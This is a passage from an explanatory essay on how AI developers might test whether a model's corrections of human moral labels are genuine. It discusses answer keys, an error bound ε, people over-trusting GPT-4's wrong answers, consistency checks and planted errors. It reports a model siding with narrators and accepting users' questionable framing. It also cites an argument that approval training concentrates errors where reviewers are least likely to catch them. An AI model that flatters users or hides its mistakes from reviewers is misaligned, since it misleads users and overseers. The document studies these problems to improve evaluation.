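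The models typically ranked among the top 25% of labelers. On average, people missed 52.7% of the concerns that were present, while the models missed 19.4%. The models were more likely to mark a concern that was absent (16.1%, compared with 10.1% for people). Some of the people's misses look like inattention. In one post, the writer called a therapist's behavior immoral, but no labeler marked any moral content.

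Skorski and Landowska inferred the answer key for these scores from the same labelers, who often disagreed. They used a version of the Dawid-Skene method, which treats departures from an inferred truth as errors, and added each model as one more labeler. Each model's labels therefore influenced the key it was scored against. The news passages had only about 1.3 human labels each, so the model supplied more than 40% of the labels on an average passage.

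A high score therefore can't show that a model has corrected an error that involves values. If most labelers share a bias about what counts as a violation of sanctity, the answer key will contain that bias, and a model that corrects it will score lower than one that reproduces it.

Skorski and Landowska have some evidence from outside the labels for their view that people overlook moral content. They showed an independent expert a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases. But a model that is good at recognizing that a post expresses loyalty could still have omission bias when deciding whether the loyalty is justified.

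### How often are people wrong?

Without an answer key, a developer could instead assume a limit on how often people err. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggested such an assumption in 2025 for systems that rely on human judgment. It says that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones:

P(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from μ

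Here μ describes how often each question comes up, and the limit means little until someone specifies μ. Suppose people are wrong on 5% of 1,000 everyday questions, 60 of which are about drugs. If all 50 errors were among those 60, the assumption would still hold for the full set, but a model that used people's answers only on drug questions would get a wrong answer five times out of six.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Irving replied that more resources, such as larger teams with more time and expertise, sometimes produce more accurate answers. Comparing these with ordinary answers, he said, gives "some purchase on ε" if μ is known. He added that developers might also choose ε by raising it until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little. Irving admitted that this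 option "isn't amazing". It would show how much error the system can tolerate rather than how much people make.

For moral labels, more time would reveal many misreadings and lapses of attention. It would help less with biases that survive reflection, such as the order effects among philosophers. If a slow expert panel shares a bias with ordinary labelers, the two will agree, and the estimate of ε will be too low. The estimate could also be too high, because experts may hold different values from the people they are checking. For example, if a panel accepts kind lies and most labelers condemn them, the difference between their answers may not be error.

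### Asking labelers to accept the correction

The most direct check on a correction is to show it to the labeler and ask later whether she accepts it. If she does, the original label was an error by her own standard, unless she gave in to pressure or a bad argument. She may also accept a false correction because it came from a model that is usually right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested something similar with factual questions. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers first rated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and answered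 again.

GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. On those 12, people became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident still after their research. The research helped a little, in that their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. But their final answers were about 74% accurate, and they could have scored 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

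The participants' comments suggest why the research failed. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support for GPT-4's answer. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed" it, so it must be correct. Half the participants received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer, but these did not improve their accuracy. Experts who reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

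This experiment used hard questions, people without much relevant expertise, and a model from 2023, so labelers may do better on the facts of an everyday dispute. They may also do worse, because newer models are more often right and people may trust them more. Nobody would have an answer key to check whether a labeler who accepted the moral part of a correction had fixed an error or made one.

A developer can estimate how easily labelers accept false corrections by mixing in some whose truth is known, for example about what a story says. Suppose labelers accept 80% of the corrections known to be true, 40% of those known to be false, and 70% of the model's own. If they respond to the model's corrections in the same way, the share q of those that are true satisfies

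0.80q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.70

which gives q = 0.75. A quarter of the model's corrections would then be false, including about 14% of those that labelers accepted. Labelers should of course learn afterward which corrections were deliberately false.

The estimate will be too optimistic if the model's own false corrections are more convincing than the planted ones. That could easily happen if the developer trains the model on human approval. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that such training concentrates a system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Five obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. The reviewers have removed half of the errors, but a second review with the same catch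 rates would find only about 18% of the rest. Their paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument applies wherever people can't reliably judge what they approve.

### Asking the model twice

A developer can check the model without involving labelers by giving it each case in several equivalent wordings and orders. If its verdict changes, at least one of its answers is unreliable, and the developer can withhold the model's correction for that case. This check takes little effort and would detect many of the biases described above.

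A model can pass a consistency test and still be wrong, for example by calling every answer about drugs harmful, however it is worded. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the training that halved order effects did not otherwise improve the model's judgment. The model still sided with whoever was telling the story, even when the narrator changed, in 44% of everyday disputes, compared with 45% before training. It accepted a user's questionable framing of a problem slightly more often, in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

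Adding four worked examples to the prompt made the untrained model even more consistent, with only 2.1% of its verdicts changing when the options were reversed. The examples also lowered the rate at which it sided with the narrator to 27%, but raised the rate at which it accepted the user's framing to 29%. Developers should measure several biases at once, because reducing one can make another worse.

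The check also depends on the wordings being equivalent. Rewriting a story in the third person removes evidence about the narrator, so a model trained to ignore the difference would become more consistent by discarding information that a careful labeler would use.

### Planting errors

A developer can also test a model by planting errors. The developer would take labels that people had confirmed after rereading the cases and checking the facts, reverse some of them, and ask the model which labels to change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are reversed, and the model changes 120, including 90 of the reversed ones. It has found 90% of the planted errors, but the other 30 changes, a quarter of the total, overrule labels that people had confirmed.

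This test can reward a model for suppressing minority views. Suppose 100 people have confirmed their labels for a lie told out of kindness, with 60 choosing "wrong" and 40 choosing "acceptable". If the developer plants errors by reversing 10 of the 60 "wrong" labels, a model that changes every label to "wrong" will get a perfect score for detection, but it will also change the labels of the 40 people who accept the lie. If the developer reverses 10 labels on each side, the same model will find only half of the planted errors. The developer should plant errors on both sides and count how many confirmed minority labels the model changes.

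Planted errors also need to resemble real ones. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with reversed labels, students corrected random errors much more easily than errors with a pattern. A developer worried about framing could reverse labels mainly on cases described in terms of losses. Written reasons make a realistic test harder to build, because reversing a labeler's verdict leaves an explanation that contradicts it, which is easy to spot. A labeler who has really misread a case usually gives an explanation that fits her mistaken label.

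The test can't cover errors that the developer hasn't thought of. If the developer and the labelers share a false belief about overdoses, the confirmed labels will reflect it, and a model that corrects it will appear to raise false alarms. Asking labelers about some of the model's unexpected changes could reveal such a belief, as long as they check the evidence themselves instead of relying on the model.
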